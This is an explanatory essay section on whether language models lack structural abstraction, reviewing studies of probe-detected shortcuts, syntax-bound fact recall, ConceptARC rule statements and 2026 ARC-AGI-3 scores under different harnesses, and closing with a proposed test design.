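Researchers often look for unused knowledge by training a probe on a model's internal activity. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) shows why a successful probe is not enough evidence of such knowledge.

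Singh fine-tuned two language models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, to judge whether film reviews were positive. In one version, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with the label "Speaker 1" and negative ones with "Speaker 2". When 99% of the training reviews carried the capitals cue, accuracy on ordinary reviews was 49.0% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma, compared with over 90% for both without the cue. With the speaker labels, Gemma's accuracy was still 84.2%. A probe could easily read the speaker from Gemma's activations, so the model evidently encoded that information without relying on it much.

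Singh explains the harm from shortcuts geometrically. One probe finds a direction in the model's activity for the sentiment of a review, and another finds a direction for the shortcut. Singh argues that the shortcut does harm when the two directions line up. The results with speaker labels fit this explanation for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's sentiment and speaker directions were almost perpendicular, yet its accuracy was 30 percentage points lower without the speaker labels than with them. This gap was twice as large as Llama's gap on a test of word overlap, where the directions were more closely aligned.

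Singh also penalised alignment during training, and accuracy without the shortcut rose for capitals and word overlap. The gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four comparisons, which is an odd coincidence. Singh used only one random seed, so the result is worth repeating with more.

A probe that finds the true rule in a model's activity shows that the rule is present, but not whether the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the input or the network and seeing how the model then answers.

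### Facts tied to a sentence pattern

Language models can also hold a fact and fail to produce it because the question has the wrong form. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the composer of a work. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern (a fixed sequence of parts of speech). The wording was deliberately vague. One sentence for countries linked a place to its country only with the phrase "a fundamental association with", so only the pattern indicated the type of fact.

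They then tested the models on the same types of fact, in both the usual pattern and a pattern from another type. The table gives the share of correct answers for the smallest and largest models.

| Wording | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, other pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
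| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The largest model gave 94% of the answers when the sentence followed the usual pattern but only 40% when it followed another, so it knew many facts that it could not produce when the sentence changed. This fits the view that knowledge is present but unused. However, the model lacked a way to retrieve facts regardless of the sentence's form, and structural abstraction requires separating relations from surface form. The same failure can therefore involve both unused knowledge of the facts and missing abstraction over the sentences.

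Replacing words in the usual pattern with their antonyms made almost no difference, although it reversed the meaning, while replacing them with random words did make a difference. Shaib and colleagues open with an example in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but in this experiment models of every size gave the expected answer to such nonsense less than 30% of the time. The larger models also handled paraphrases of the usual sentences much better.

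Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not trained, including GPT-4o. When they replaced words with synonyms in a task that asks for the sentiment of short messages, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 on familiar patterns and 0.36 on unfamiliar ones. This evidence is weaker because they could not see GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model that failed on a sentence would probably do worse on a near-copy of it, whether or not it had linked patterns to subjects. Shaib and colleagues did not test any reasoning models.

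### Right answers from unintended rules

Puzzles offer a more direct test of abstraction, because a model can state the rule as well as apply it. The best-known set is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on ConceptARC, a collection of 480 simpler tasks built around concepts such as "inside and outside". The models had to give both the new grid and the rule. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong, and compared the results with people's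 answers from an earlier study.

In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but produced the wrong grid for the test.

When the grids were in text and the models could run Python code, o3 got 75.6% of the outputs right, slightly more than the 73% that people got right. But about 27% of the correct outputs from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The comparison with people is inexact because they saw coloured pictures where the models saw numbers, and about a fifth of the rules people gave for correct outputs were missing or too unclear to classify.

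Beger and colleagues' figures also show that models' outputs were right less often with unintended rules. The table, calculated from their results for text, gives the share of tasks in which each model stated the intended rule, and how often its output was right with each kind of rule.

| Model | Stated the intended rule | Output right with intended rule | Output right with unintended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
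| o3 | 57% | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 77% | 36% |

The unintended rules all worked on the examples but failed on about half of the new grids, or more in Claude's case. They were therefore shortcuts within a single puzzle. When such a rule happens to give the right answer, an accuracy score does not distinguish that success from one where the model understood the task.

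When the models received pictures, output accuracy understated their competence instead of overstating it. They stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid: 40.0% against 29.2% for o3, 23.5% against 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% against 6.9% for Claude. Here the models had found the abstraction but could not carry it out. For example, they often misjudged the size of the grid.

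A model may not have used the rule it states to reach its answer, although the rule and the output matched in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's rule fell into the same category every time in only 54% to 56% of the tasks they could compare. The question of whether a model "has" the abstraction for a given puzzle may therefore have no yes-or-no answer, since the model can find the intended rule on one attempt and miss it on the next.

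All three models date from 2025. Beger and colleagues ran a small test on a newer one, GPT-5.2, in which they replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&" and changed nothing else. Over two runs, average accuracy fell from 79.0% to 65.2% on the first version of ARC and from 23.0% to 15.1% on the second. The model kept most of its accuracy on the first version, but part of its success evidently depended on the digits, perhaps because it was trained on puzzles in that format. Symbols may also be harder for a language model to process in rows and columns.

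### ARC-AGI scores in 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, raise the most doubt about missing structure. The benchmark replaces the earlier grid puzzles with small games that have no instructions. Players have to experiment to learn what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The foundation reports that people can solve every game.

No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its release, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The benchmark divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed and squares the result, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for that level. A model can therefore score very low because it took many more actions than a person, as well as because it failed.

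| Model | Date | Standard harness | With the developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between models, and the Provider Adapter harness as a measure of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised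 reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the figures came from different harnesses.

The 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's own figure, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It may not cover the same games as the 7.8%, since it is almost five times as high, while the title of OpenAI's account, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), mentions only a tripling.

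Astra's two scores are a large-scale example of unused ability. The model was the same under both harnesses, and keeping its earlier reasoning was enough to raise its score by 37 points. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness. The extra points did not come from instructions on how to play. The Decoder quotes Chollet as ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepting general settings available to every customer.

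A harness can itself supply the abstract structure. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who wrote the harness supplied the abstraction for the first game.

ARC Prize also examined Astra's notes, which recorded object positions, the effect of each control and the planned order of moves in a compact notation the model had made up for the game. In runs with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A record of a game's rules that is separate from the game's appearance, and that the model uses to plan in new positions, comes close to the definition of structural abstraction.

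There are reasons to doubt how far this carries over. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. The article cites Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

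That pattern suggests that the model recognises a type of game rather than being able to work out any game, though a few games from one private benchmark are too few to be sure. Astra also appeared after the format became public. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that its games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Which systems the description still fits

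Many small networks trained on a single source can still fairly be described as lacking structural abstraction. For example, Patel and Soltanalian's fully connected network found paths in small networks of points but did much worse on larger ones. That description doesn't fit Kina and Petersen's X-ray networks, which had learned signs of the disease but gave more weight to the drain.

The claim that models lack structural abstraction was true of the reasoning models of 2025 for only some concepts. When they read the grids as text, they stated the intended rule in roughly half of the ConceptARC tasks. But in tasks about which object lies in front of another, 71% of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended, and few of the models' rules mentioned depth. The claim is no longer credible for GPT-6 Astra in games with fixed rules. It is still unclear whether it holds for unfamiliar combinations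 of rules or for problems without a definite goal.

A better test would use new, private puzzles in which the intended rule and the most likely shortcut both fit the examples but give different answers on the test grid. Some puzzles would combine familiar rules in unfamiliar ways. The experimenters would present each puzzle in digits, in symbols and as a picture, and ask the model for the rule, its answer and its confidence. They would then repeat the puzzles, first giving the model the intended rule, and then using a harness that preserves its reasoning.

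| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| States the intended rule but gives a wrong answer | The structure is present, and the model fails to apply it |
| Succeeds only when the harness preserves its reasoning | The model can find the structure but loses it between steps |
| Succeeds with digits and fails with symbols | The model's rule depends on surface content |
| Succeeds only when given the rule | The model can apply the structure but did not find it |
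| Fails under every condition | The structure is missing, or none of the conditions brought it out |

The confidence figures would be most informative on the test grids, where the two rules disagree. A model that had learned both rules and weighed them properly would be less confident there than on grids where they agree. A model that gave the shortcut's answer with 95% confidence each time would be overconfident, even if a probe could find the intended rule in its activations.
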